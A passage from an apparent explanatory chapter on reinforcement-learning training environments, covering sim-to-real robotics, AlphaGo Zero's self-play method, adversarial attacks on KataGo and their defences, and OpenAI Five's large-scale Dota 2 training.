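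Simulation still works well for teaching robots some ways of handling objects. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) calls reinforcement learning in simulation the "workhorse" for turning objects in the hand, grasping with a hand and arm together, and skills that require controlled force. *DeXtreme* (2022) repeated OpenAI's block task with a different hand in an open laboratory, whereas OpenAI's hand had worked inside a cage of cameras.

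The tools have also improved. Nvidia has released *Isaac Lab* (2025), a newer framework for training robots on graphics processors. The physics engine Newton can use MuJoCo's solver with its own collision detection, which handles hollow and irregular shapes, according to Newton's *MuJoCo Integration*. Language models can now write reward functions for simulated robots. Rewards written by one such system, Eureka, beat those written by experts in 83% of 29 environments, according to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*.

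The 2026 navigation paper cites a finding that robots can navigate better in the real world after training in a less detailed simulator. Extra detail may slow training or give the policy more simulator errors to exploit.

The errors that random variation can cover depend on what the simulator represents. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) notes that builders usually match the simulator to the robot first, so that the range of simulations will include something close to reality. If the simulator's friction value is wrong, a wide enough range will include the right one. Random pushes can also stand in for small effects that the simulator lacks, as they did for OpenAI's robot hand. But a policy can't learn how a towel folds from a simulator that has only rigid objects, however widely the friction varies.

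Simulation therefore ended the shortage of practice for walking and some hand skills, where the simulated physics was close enough to reality that random variation could make up for the remaining errors. Developers could also generate unlimited practice for folding laundry or plugging in cables, but much of it would train robots on the wrong physics.

### Human demonstrations and pretrained models

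Many groups now begin with human demonstrations instead. A person controls the robot remotely, or wears a device that records their hand movements, and a network learns to imitate the recording. When someone folds a real towel, the physics is already correct, and nobody has to write a reward that distinguishes a good fold from a bad one. Demonstrations also avoid sparse rewards, because the network trains on successful attempts from the beginning.

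The network often has prior knowledge too. A vision-language-action model starts from a model pretrained on images and text, then learns from demonstrations to turn camera images and written instructions into movements. It may already be able to recognise a towel and interpret the instruction "fold it in half", which a policy trained from scratch in a simulator would have to learn. A similar change made agents better at using websites after Universe.

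But demonstrations bring back the limits of practice on real hardware. Each one takes as long as the task, so collecting ten times as many takes about ten times as many hours of human work. Demonstrating is also hard when the robot has many fingers or the task depends on exact forces, which helps explain why simulation remains common for those skills.

Groups therefore combine the methods. A model can learn a task roughly from demonstrations, then improve through practice in simulation or on the robot. Simulation can also produce reusable skills rather than a finished policy. In *ASPIRE* (2026), a language model writes programs to control a robot and keeps a library of skills it discovered in simulation. When the model controlled a different, real robot, the library raised its success rate at lifting a drink can from 65% to 95%. On a drawer task, the model succeeded 55% of the time with the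 library and had not produced a working program without it. The model still had to adapt its programs by trying them on the real robot. *RoboBridge* (2026) found that skills developed in simulation helped a real robot immediately, and that ten episodes of practice on the robot improved them further.

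## Go: learning from self-play under exact rules

A program can reproduce the game of Go exactly by following its rules, whereas a simulated robot hand only approximates a real one. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A computer can apply these rules with very little computation, and it can return to any earlier position.

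Even scoring needed some care, because human players usually stop early and agree on which stones are beyond saving. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that human scoring rules are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries. The DeepMind team therefore trained its program under Tromp-Taylor rules, which a computer can apply to any final position.

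Researchers lacked good opponents and good examples. *Learning to Play* notes that nobody had found reliable hand-written rules for judging a Go position. The best programs played like strong amateurs, and an agent that practises only against one of them, such as Pachi in Gym's Go environments, has little left to learn once it wins every game. Records of expert games were limited in number, and a program that imitates experts may never play much better than they do.

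### From human games to self-play

DeepMind built the first version of its Go program, AlphaGo, by training a policy network to predict human experts' moves, then improving it by reinforcement learning. A separate value network learned to predict the winner from any position, using games that the policy network had played against itself. During a match, AlphaGo used both networks to search ahead.

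This version beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. Self-play already produced some of the stronger version's training data. DeepMind trained the value network on games between copies of the whole program and repeated that process several times.

AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, started with random moves and learned only from games against itself. In DeepMind's announcement, Silver and Hassabis (2017) argued that human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable for some problems.

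### The AlphaGo Zero loop

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. Given a position s, it outputs a vector **p**, which contains a probability for every possible move, and a value v between −1 (loss) and 1 (win), which predicts the result for the player to move. At first both outputs are meaningless because the network's weights are random.

Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly picks the move with the highest value of

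Q + k P √n / (1 + N).

Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move. P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have tried it, n is the total for all moves from that position, and k is a constant. The search therefore tends to choose a move if it has led to good positions, or if the network gives it a high probability and few simulations have tried it. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path. This is a form of Monte Carlo tree search.

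The search then turns the number of visits to each move into a new set of probabilities, **π**. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search keeps finding good positions after it and visits it in 600 of 1,600 simulations. Its new probability is 37.5%. These search probabilities usually favour much stronger moves than the network's own probabilities do.

The program picks moves for both sides from **π** until the game ends. For the first 30 moves, it chooses at random in proportion to how often the search visited each move, so that games differ. After that, it plays the most visited move. Noise added at the start of each search lets it try any legal move. The final score determines z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. The program stores the position, the search probabilities and the result for every turn.

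Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error in predicting the winner. For a position the network valued at 0.6, the error is 0.16 if the player to move went on to win and 2.56 if that player lost. The second term, −Σ πₐ log pₐ over all moves a, is smallest when the network's probabilities p match the search's probabilities π. The last term is the sum of the squared weights times a small constant c, here 0.0001, which helps keep the network from fitting noise in the training data.

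The improved network makes the next search stronger, which produces better games to learn from. DeepMind tested each new network in 400 games against the current best one. If the new network won more than 55% of them, it replaced the current best one and generated the next games, in batches of 25,000.

On Atari, search had far outscored learning but was very slow. AlphaGo Zero trained its network on the results of search, so the network gradually learned to choose in one step moves that had taken 1,600 simulations to find. Other researchers had trained an Atari network on search results in 2014, but their search never used the trained network, so the search could not get stronger.

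### Games, machines and match results

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0, running on 4 of Google's specialised chips (TPUs) against its opponent's 48. DeepMind then trained a network twice as deep for 40 days on 29 million games. It won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, a version that used the same learning algorithm but started from human games and hand-designed features. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

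Silver and colleagues trained the three-day network on 64 graphics processors and 19 ordinary servers, but did not report how many machines played the games. Those machines probably did much more of the computation. If a typical game lasts about 200 moves, 4.9 million games at 0.4 seconds a move add up to about twelve years of playing time. Finishing in three days would have required running about 1,500 games at a time.

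DeepMind did publish how it divided hardware between self-play and training for AlphaZero, a more general version that also learned chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that 5,000 first-generation TPUs generated games and 64 second-generation TPUs trained the network. About 99% of the chips were generating games, though their share of the computing power was smaller because the training chips were faster. Most of the computation for generating games went into evaluating positions during the search, since applying the rules takes very little.

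| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent in a 100-game match | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero after three days | 60 | 0 | 40 |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs whose evaluation rules people had refined by hand. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and relied on its network to pick the promising ones. The programs ran on different hardware, so their match isn't a clean comparison of the methods.

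DeepMind used the AlphaZero method for every game but trained a separate network for each. It kept nearly the same settings throughout, adjusting only the exploration noise to the typical number of legal moves. The results also show that the method did not need some of Go's convenient features. A Go position keeps its meaning when the board is rotated or reflected, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from eight versions of every position. Chess lacks this symmetry and often ends in a draw, yet the method still worked.

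To measure the value of human examples, DeepMind trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture to imitate players on an online Go server. This network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero and was stronger at first, but with DeepMind's computing power, AlphaGo Zero surpassed its playing strength within 24 hours.

Network design and search contributed to the 100–0 result along with self-play. DeepMind compared network designs on a fixed set of games and measured strength on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Switching to a newer type of network added over 600 points, and combining the policy and value networks added about another 600. The final network was rated 3,055 when it played its first choice without searching and 5,185 when it searched.

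The earlier programs NeuroGo and RLGO had also learned Go by self-play, but reached only a weak amateur level. They had the same rules and an unlimited supply of games. Later programs surpassed them through better networks, more computing power and the use of search during training, so a lack of environments had not held Go programs back.

### An opponent that keeps pace

A beginner-level program might beat a champion once in a million games, so it would almost never have a win to compare with its losses. Against a copy of itself, it wins about half the time, however badly it plays.

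Information theory gives a measure of the difference. If the chance of winning is p, the result of one game carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is 1 bit when p is 0.5, about 0.14 bits when p is 0.02, and about 0.00002 bits when p is one in a million. As the learner improves, so does the copy it plays against, and p stays near one half. Self-play therefore provides a curriculum without anyone having to rank tasks by difficulty.

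AlphaGo Zero learns from a search that provides a target for every move, whereas GRPO learns by comparing groups of attempts. But the search also depends on training data that includes both wins and losses. A value network trained only on defeats would predict defeat for every position, so it could not help the search tell good moves from bad ones.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, had to solve this problem without self-play. They wanted to train a program from random weights to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, but a random player almost always loses to it. They first trained the learner against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved to a later one whenever the learner won often enough. Once it could beat the strongest version playing without search, they gradually let KataGo search more. They also used KataGo's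 extra training targets, such as predicting who will own each point on the board, so the learner could learn even from games it lost.

Equal opponents also help explain why Go programs could learn without prior knowledge, while web agents needed it. Even a game between two random Go players has a winner, which gives the program a result to learn from, whereas a web agent that types at random almost never completes a form.

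An even contest doesn't guarantee progress, though. In rock-paper-scissors, a player can switch from rock to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, beating its previous strategy each time without improving overall. Idealised versions of self-play avoid this and converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but practical versions aren't guaranteed to. AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly during training, and DeepMind saw no cycling. Unlike human beginners, who learn ladders (long capturing sequences) early, AlphaGo Zero learned them late.

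### Attacks on KataGo

KataGo learns by self-play, much like AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues' attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. The attacker could also query KataGo's network to predict replies.

The first successful attack exploited the scoring rules. The attacker scattered a few stones in KataGo's territory and then got it to pass, which let the game end. Human players would normally treat such stones as dead, but under Tromp-Taylor rules they kept KataGo from scoring that territory. The attacker won 99.9% of games while KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. The researchers blocked the attack by forbidding KataGo to pass too soon, then trained another attacker.

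The new attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million simulations per move, which would take over an hour a move on good home hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

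Amateurs could beat the attacker. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, learned the ring attack from its games and used it without a computer's help to win over 90% of games against a top KataGo bot. Pelrine won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost certainly beat any opponent. People had studied KataGo's play since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

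KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the updated KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks might evaluate a group's safety using a local rule that fails on large rings. The researchers then trained new attackers against each defence.

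| Defence | New attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions, December 2023 version | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from attack positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from attack positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
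| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing.

The defences made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, reports that the 65% win rate in the table fell to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 simulations. The separately trained attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% at 4,096 simulations. But none of the defences stopped every new attack, and several attacks needed less than a tenth of the defender's training compute.

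The transformer had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against a copy of itself has little incentive to explore unusual positions. If neither copy can handle rings, neither will exploit the other's mistakes with them.

Missing positions can't be the whole explanation, however. In the nine-round defence, 18% of the training games were against an attacker, and the defender learned to beat every attacker it trained against. It then lost to new versions of the ring that people find no harder to handle, so it hadn't learned the general idea from the many rings in its training games. Tseng and colleagues think training on many more kinds of attack might work, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defences. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents.

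Ke Jie, a former world number one who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, discussed the weakness in a 2026 live stream. He said people could now beat the best programs by deliberately playing like a fool, even after giving them nine handicap stones. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) also reports that he believes knowing the trick would have guaranteed a win against AlphaGo. Nobody has tested that, but Wang and colleagues cite an attack that won 65% of games against a replica of AlphaZero when the replica used 800 simulations per move.

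A more conventional human victory came in July 2026, when the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called Shin the first person to defeat KataGo, which overlooks Pelrine's wins. The conditions favored Shin, as 凤凰网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) shows. In the deciding game he had a two-stone head start and five hours to think, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. He won it by avoiding fights and securing territory, so the result is weak evidence about the blind spot.

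KataGo has since moved to transformer networks. In its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, the Go analysis service AI Sensei reports stronger play and fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Tseng and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that the new architecture alone will remove the weakness.

### Why Go suited self-play

In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues say their method is most directly suited to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both players can see the full state of the game. Their account of what the program needed to know and the attacks on KataGo suggest four conditions for AlphaGo Zero's success.

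The rules were exact, so the search could follow thousands of imagined moves without accumulating errors. DeepMind's later program MuZero searched using a model of the game it had learned itself, and played about as well. But it still practised in games that followed the exact rules.

The result of each game was also certain, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from 29 million games without a person checking any of them. The passing attack shows that an exact scoring rule can differ from what players mean by winning, but the difference rarely matters in ordinary games.

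Go has two opposing sides, so a program playing against itself faced an opponent of about its own strength, which kept the games at the right difficulty. Folding towels doesn't get harder as a robot improves at it, so someone has to supply harder tasks. Self-play also limits what the program learns, because positions that neither side seeks out rarely appear in training.

Finally, the simulated game was identical to the game played in a match, so AlphaGo Zero did not need to train on random variations of the rules.

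Silver and Hassabis hoped that similar techniques would help with protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials. None of these has an opponent, and a simulation of a material is only as accurate as the physics it uses. For language models, formal mathematics comes closest to Go, because a proof checker applies exact rules and gives a definite result, but it has no opponent either. The video game Dota 2 has two opposed sides and a clear winner, and OpenAI's agents learned it by self-play without searching ahead.

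## Dota 2: self-play at large scale in a commercial game

Dota 2 is an online video game that Valve released in 2013. Two teams of five players start in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one character, called a hero, chosen from a pool of more than a hundred with different abilities. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps keep marching from each base towards the other. Heroes earn gold and experience by killing creeps and enemy heroes, and spend the gold on items that make them stronger. The first team to destroy the main building in the enemy's base wins, usually after about 45 minutes.

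OpenAI chose Dota 2 because it seemed beyond the reach of existing algorithms. In its account of the final match, OpenAI (2019) says it had expected to need new methods for planning over long periods, but that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale". Its agent, OpenAI Five, learned by self-play with a published algorithm and beat the reigning world champions in April 2019.

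### Why Dota 2 is harder than Go

The main technical account is *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019). The table combines that paper's comparison of Dota 2 and Go with an estimate of how fast the rules run, taken from the project's first announcement (OpenAI, 2018).

| | Go | Dota 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in a game | About 150 | About 20,000 per hero |
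| Possible actions at each decision | About 250 | 8,000 to 80,000, depending on the hero |
| Numbers in one observation | About 6,000 | About 16,000 |
| What a player can see | The whole board | The area around the team's own units and buildings |
| Time to compute one step of the game | Nanoseconds | Milliseconds |

When an enemy hero walks out of sight, a team has to guess whether the hero has gone to collect gold or prepare an ambush, so the policy needs a memory of earlier observations. Most single actions, such as a step to the left, barely affect the result, which makes it hard to tell which actions won the game. The five heroes on a team also have to coordinate.

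Unlike AlphaGo Zero, OpenAI Five didn't search ahead. A Dota player can't see the full state of the game, and the rules fill hundreds of thousands of lines of code, which makes the game slow to simulate.

### Turning the game into an environment

Valve already offered a programming interface for writing computer-controlled players. It gave a program the part of the game its team could see and accepted commands. OpenAI built a Gym environment around this interface by loading a small server into the running game. When the agent called `step`, the server passed its action to the game and returned the next observation. Unlike the programs in Universe, the game waited if no action had arrived. Reading the game's state was slow at first, so Valve helped add a faster method. OpenAI then packaged the game in a container and ran many copies on each machine.

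The agent received lists of numbers, such as each unit's position and health, instead of a picture. Drawing the screen in every training game would have multiplied the computation needed. The lists also gave the agent an advantage, because it saw everything visible to its team at once, while a person has to move the view and click on things. OpenAI Five's average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, slightly faster than the roughly 250 milliseconds typical of people in laboratory tests.

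OpenAI limited the agent to 17 of the game's 117 heroes and barred both sides from using items that let one player control several units. Hand-written scripts bought items, chose which abilities to improve and steered the courier, a unit that carries purchases to the heroes.

The small pool of heroes also made it easier to choose a team. Before a professional game, the sides take turns picking heroes, and a bad selection can decide the result. With 17 heroes there are 4,900,896 ways to form two teams. OpenAI computed the agent's predicted chance of winning for every one, then searched for the best pick at each turn. As the researcher Alex Irpan (2019) pointed out after the final match, this method fails with the full pool, because 117 heroes can form two teams in about 22 quadrillion ways.

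### A hand-made reward

The agent's real goal was to win, but a win is far away for most of the game. Berner and colleagues describe how far ahead an agent looks by its horizon,

H = T / (1 − γ),

where T is the game time between decisions, 0.133 seconds, and γ is the discount factor. A reward t seconds away keeps roughly e^(−t/H) of its value. With a horizon of three minutes, a win 45 minutes away counts for about three ten-millionths of its full value.

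OpenAI therefore rewarded things that players generally consider good. Team members set the size of each reward from their own knowledge of the game and changed it little afterwards.

| Event | Reward before adjustments |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | +5 for every hero on the team |
| Destroying one of the enemy's barracks | +6 for every hero on the team |
| Gaining 1,000 gold | +6 for the hero |
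| Gaining 1,000 experience points | +2 for the hero |
| Dying | −1 for the hero |

Killing an enemy hero carried a small penalty of 0.6, because the gold and experience from the kill already made it very rewarding.

Heroes become much more powerful during a game and so collect rewards faster. To offset this, OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes played. After 40 minutes, collecting 1,000 gold earned a reward of only about 0.8. OpenAI also subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward, so that two copies of the agent could not both gain reward by leaving each other alone.

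The last adjustment controlled how much teammates shared. If a hero's own reward is x and the team's average is m, the hero received

r = (1 − τ)x + τm,

where OpenAI called τ "team spirit". Suppose one hero earns 6 and the other four earn nothing. With τ at 0.3, that hero receives 4.56 and each teammate 0.36. With τ at 1, all five receive 1.2. Low values worked better at the beginning, when a hero had to learn which of its own actions were useful. OpenAI later raised τ to 1, because a team wins or loses together.

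In a small experiment, OpenAI removed all of this and rewarded only the final result. The agent still learned to beat OpenAI's hand-written program consistently, though it needed far more experience than agents with the detailed reward. The experiment ended with the agent well below professional level, so it is unclear whether the hand-made reward was necessary or only made training practical.

### The training system

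Ordinary processors ran the games. Each game ran at about half normal speed, because a machine could then run slightly more than twice as many games at once. A pool of graphics processors ran the policy and sent back actions. A second pool, the optimisers, used the resulting experience to update the policy and published new weights about once a minute.

The policy was a neural network with about 159 million weights, most of them in the part that handled memory. Five copies with identical weights each controlled one of the team's five heroes. Each copy kept its own memory and received an input identifying its hero.

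The learning algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The network also predicts how much discounted reward is still to come, and an action's advantage A measures how much better things went than predicted. Let u be the action's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the agent took it. PPO adjusts the weights to increase the average of

min(uA, clip(u, 0.8, 1.2) A),

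where clip keeps u between 0.8 and 1.2. If a good action had a probability of 10%, this formula gives no further reason to raise it once it reaches 12%. The limit keeps one batch of unusual games from changing the policy too much.

PPO works best on games that the current policy has just played. At first, OpenAI waited for each game to end before using its data, which could by then be hours old and often harmed learning. The final system sent data after every 34 seconds of play. In small experiments, even a few minutes of extra delay slowed learning considerably. Using the same data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it about six times stopped one agent from becoming competent. The algorithm therefore needed a constant supply of new games, partly because it learned so little from each one, which Dwarkesh Patel's essay argues is also true of today's models.

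The agent played 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against earlier versions. Playing only its current self might have made it forget how to beat older strategies. The system gave each of the N stored versions a score qᵢ and chose version i with a probability pᵢ proportional to e^(qᵢ). Whenever the current agent beat version i, qᵢ fell by 0.01/(N pᵢ). Dividing by pᵢ kept a version's score from falling faster merely because the system chose it more often. Old versions that always lost gradually dropped out of use, leaving those that still won some games.

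OpenAI also varied the games by picking both teams at random and randomly changing the heroes' starting health, speed, gold and level. The scripts randomly altered which items the heroes bought, using records of human games to choose substitutes. The system used no other human game data.

OpenAI first used this variation on an earlier agent for one-on-one games. In March 2017 that agent beat other programs but got confused against people. OpenAI reports that it started beating people after the team varied the units' properties in training. Later, one test player kept beating the agent but began losing after the team increased the variation. Neither was a controlled comparison, but the pattern resembles the robot hand's gains from training with random physics.

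Some of the variation helped the agent to explore. Roshan, a powerful monster, kills inexperienced heroes, so early agents would have learned never to approach it. OpenAI set Roshan's health randomly between zero and full, which let early agents win some of these fights. OpenAI also assigned heroes to particular routes across the map and penalised them for leaving, but a later test showed that this had made little difference.

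### Practice and results

In June 2018 the agent was playing 180 years of Dota a day on 256 graphics processors and 128,000 processor cores. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) gives the figure as 900 years, counting each of the five heroes separately. By the final match the agent had played about 45,000 years in total, or roughly 500 million games if each lasted 45 minutes. By comparison, AlphaGo Zero's longest run used 29 million games of Go.

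OpenAI Five trained for about 180 days, spread over ten months. By the final match, updating the network had taken 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, or just over two years' work for a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second. Berner and colleagues estimate that updating the network accounted for only about 30% of spending, with another 30% going to choosing actions and 30% to running the game itself, which was a negligible expense in Go.

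The agent's matches against strong players show how its level changed.

| Date | Opponent | Games won by OpenAI Five | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2 | 1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1 | 2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese stars, one game each | 0 | 2 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 | 0 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4 | 0 |
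| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3 | 0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2 | 0 |

In the game the agent lost on 5 August, the audience had deliberately picked bad heroes for it. Before play began, the agent estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% (OpenAI, 2018).

The losses later that month came at The International, the game's main annual tournament. Until shortly before the tournament, every hero had its own invulnerable courier. The couriers kept bringing healing items, so the agent's heroes could attack almost without pause. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the team switched to the normal single courier only six days before the results were announced, but it did not blame the change for the defeats.

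OpenAI attributes the improvement between August and April to eight times as much training computation. The final agent beat the August agent in 99.9% of games, though they played a version of Dota that only the final agent had trained on. But the team also enlarged the network from 44 million to 157 million weights days after the tournament, and kept adding to the information the agent received and the actions it could take.

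After beating OG, OpenAI opened the agent to the public for four days. It won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games, or 99.4%. Human players abandoned 3,140 of those games, some before the fighting started. Without the abandoned games, the rate is 99.0%. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that 29 teams won at least once, and that one of them won 10 of the 42 games the agent lost.

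This is strong evidence that the agent could handle ordinary human play, including strategies it had never seen, but weaker evidence that it had no serious blind spot. People studied KataGo for years before a trained attacker showed that it had trouble with rings of stones, and nobody trained such an attacker against OpenAI Five.

### Surgery and Rerun

The rules of board games are fixed, but Valve changed Dota 2 about every two weeks. OpenAI also kept expanding what the agent could observe and control. Restarting training after each change would have been impractical, so the team developed what it called surgery, a set of methods for adapting a trained network to a changed environment or enlarging it without losing skill.

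Suppose a layer of the network multiplies the observations x by a table of weights W, and OpenAI wants to add a new observation, the time until the next creeps appear. It extends the table to [W 0], with zeros for the new observation. The layer's output doesn't change, so the agent plays as before. Training moves the new weights away from zero if the information is useful. To add units inside the network, OpenAI gave them random incoming weights and set their outgoing weights to zero, so they had no effect on later layers at first.

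This trick failed when the team doubled the size of the network's memory. The memory feeds back into itself, and if all the new weights were zero, training could never make the new units differ from one another. OpenAI used small random weights instead, choosing the largest that didn't noticeably weaken the agent.

OpenAI had to introduce new actions gradually. A Dota player can pay gold to bring a dead hero back immediately, which is called buyback. When OpenAI moved this decision from a script to the network all at once, the network used buyback badly, and the agent began adapting its whole strategy to games in which every player used it badly. The team therefore introduced such changes in a small share of training games and slowly raised that share to 100%, reverting if the agent's skill fell.

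OpenAI performed more than twenty successful operations in ten months. One of them moved the agent to a new version of the game eight days before the match with OG. But the methods couldn't easily remove anything from the network, so it kept inputs that no longer had a purpose.

To measure the benefits and drawbacks of surgery, the team trained a second agent, Rerun, from random weights in the final environment with the final network design. Training Rerun took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the computation used for the original agent. It beat the final OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games and was still improving when the team stopped it.

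Twenty fresh starts of two months each would have taken roughly 40 months instead of 10. Surgery avoided that delay but left the agent weaker than one trained from scratch. Rerun also depended on ten months of lessons about which observations, rewards and settings worked. The result suggests that a finished environment can save a lot of computation, although some of the saving may have come from the better network and settings.

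Rerun's training revealed another benefit of the slower route. The Divine Rapier is a powerful item that drops when its owner dies, and an enemy can then pick it up. Once Rerun's agents began using it, their skill declined, and it resumed rising only after OpenAI banned the item. The original agent had first encountered the Rapier late in training, without a similar decline. Berner and colleagues suspect the reason was how fully the heroes shared rewards by then.

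### How much faster larger batches made learning

A batch is the experience used for one update of the network. OpenAI Five used batches of one to three million time steps. To find out how much such large batches helped, the team ran shorter experiments with different batch sizes. Doubling the batch size meant doubling nearly all the hardware, including the machines that ran the games.

The researchers measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating on which random play scores 0 and a lead of about 8.3 points means winning 80% of games. For a chosen rating, they defined

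speedup = updates the baseline needs ÷ updates the larger batch needs.

The baseline used batches of about 123,000 time steps, and Rerun used batches of 983,000, eight times as large. Training with the larger batch reached a rating of 175 about 2.5 times as fast but used about 3.2 times as much computation in total. If the same speedup held throughout training, Rerun would have taken five months instead of two on the baseline's hardware.

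The rating of 175 is still early in training, since the version that beat OG scored 254. Larger batches helped more at higher ratings, so they may be more worthwhile later in training. The researchers lacked the resources to tune the other settings for each batch size or to repeat every experiment. Within those limits, extra hardware mainly shortened training, while increasing the total compute needed to reach a given skill level.

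### What scale bought

OpenAI Five is good evidence that games this long don't require a new kind of algorithm, which many researchers, including OpenAI's own, had thought necessary before the project. When the team extended an already skilled agent's horizon from three minutes to between six and twelve, the agent got better, so PPO was learning from consequences many minutes away.

Another Dota-like game would not have made the agent better at Dota, because self-play already gave it unlimited opponents and it needed more games against them. The environment still affected the cost, since running it took a third of the money and the algorithm could barely reuse the game data. Berner and colleagues expect the same approach to work in any contest between two sides that can run in hundreds of thousands of copies at once, but few useful tasks outside games meet both conditions.

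DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned the strategy game StarCraft II at about the same time, needed more help from people. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reports that it first learned to imitate players in 971,000 recorded games. It then practised in a league that included "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in the main agents, and reached a level above 99.8% of ranked players. In a simplified test, an agent without human data had a rating of 149, against 1,540 for one that used it fully. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that agents in ordinary self-play kept abandoning strategies that were hard to learn, even when they were good. OpenAI Five did not imitate human games, but its detailed reward also contained human knowledge of good play.

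OpenAI Five could play only Dota, and only part of the game. The network's inputs and outputs were specific to Dota, so it could not have been connected to StarCraft without rebuilding both. In a small experiment, training with 80 heroes instead of 17 slowed early learning by only about 20%. But when OpenAI spent several weeks training a full-size agent on up to 25 heroes, its play with the new heroes reached only about the 95th percentile of human players and was improving too slowly to be ready for the match with OG. The team didn't have time to find out why. The agent did adapt to playing alongside human teammates, although it had trained only with copies of itself. OpenAI was also able to reuse the training software to teach its robot hand to turn a block.

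## Games and levels generated by program

Like the Atari agents, OpenAI Five practised and competed in the same game world. Such an agent can do well by memorising, as the Brute did on Atari, and by 2018 researchers had good evidence that many learning agents also memorised. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reports that agents trained on a fixed set of levels in simple arcade games overfitted heavily, doing well on the levels they had practised and badly on new ones.

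OpenAI's Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels, later showed how misleading training scores can be. In one experiment in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels, always starting from the first, much as in an Atari game. In most of the games, they became competent at the first several levels. The researchers then tested them on randomly chosen levels and found that they had learned almost nothing about playing the games in general.

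People can't design levels by the thousand, but a program can. Game developers call this procedural generation.

### Levels from a seed

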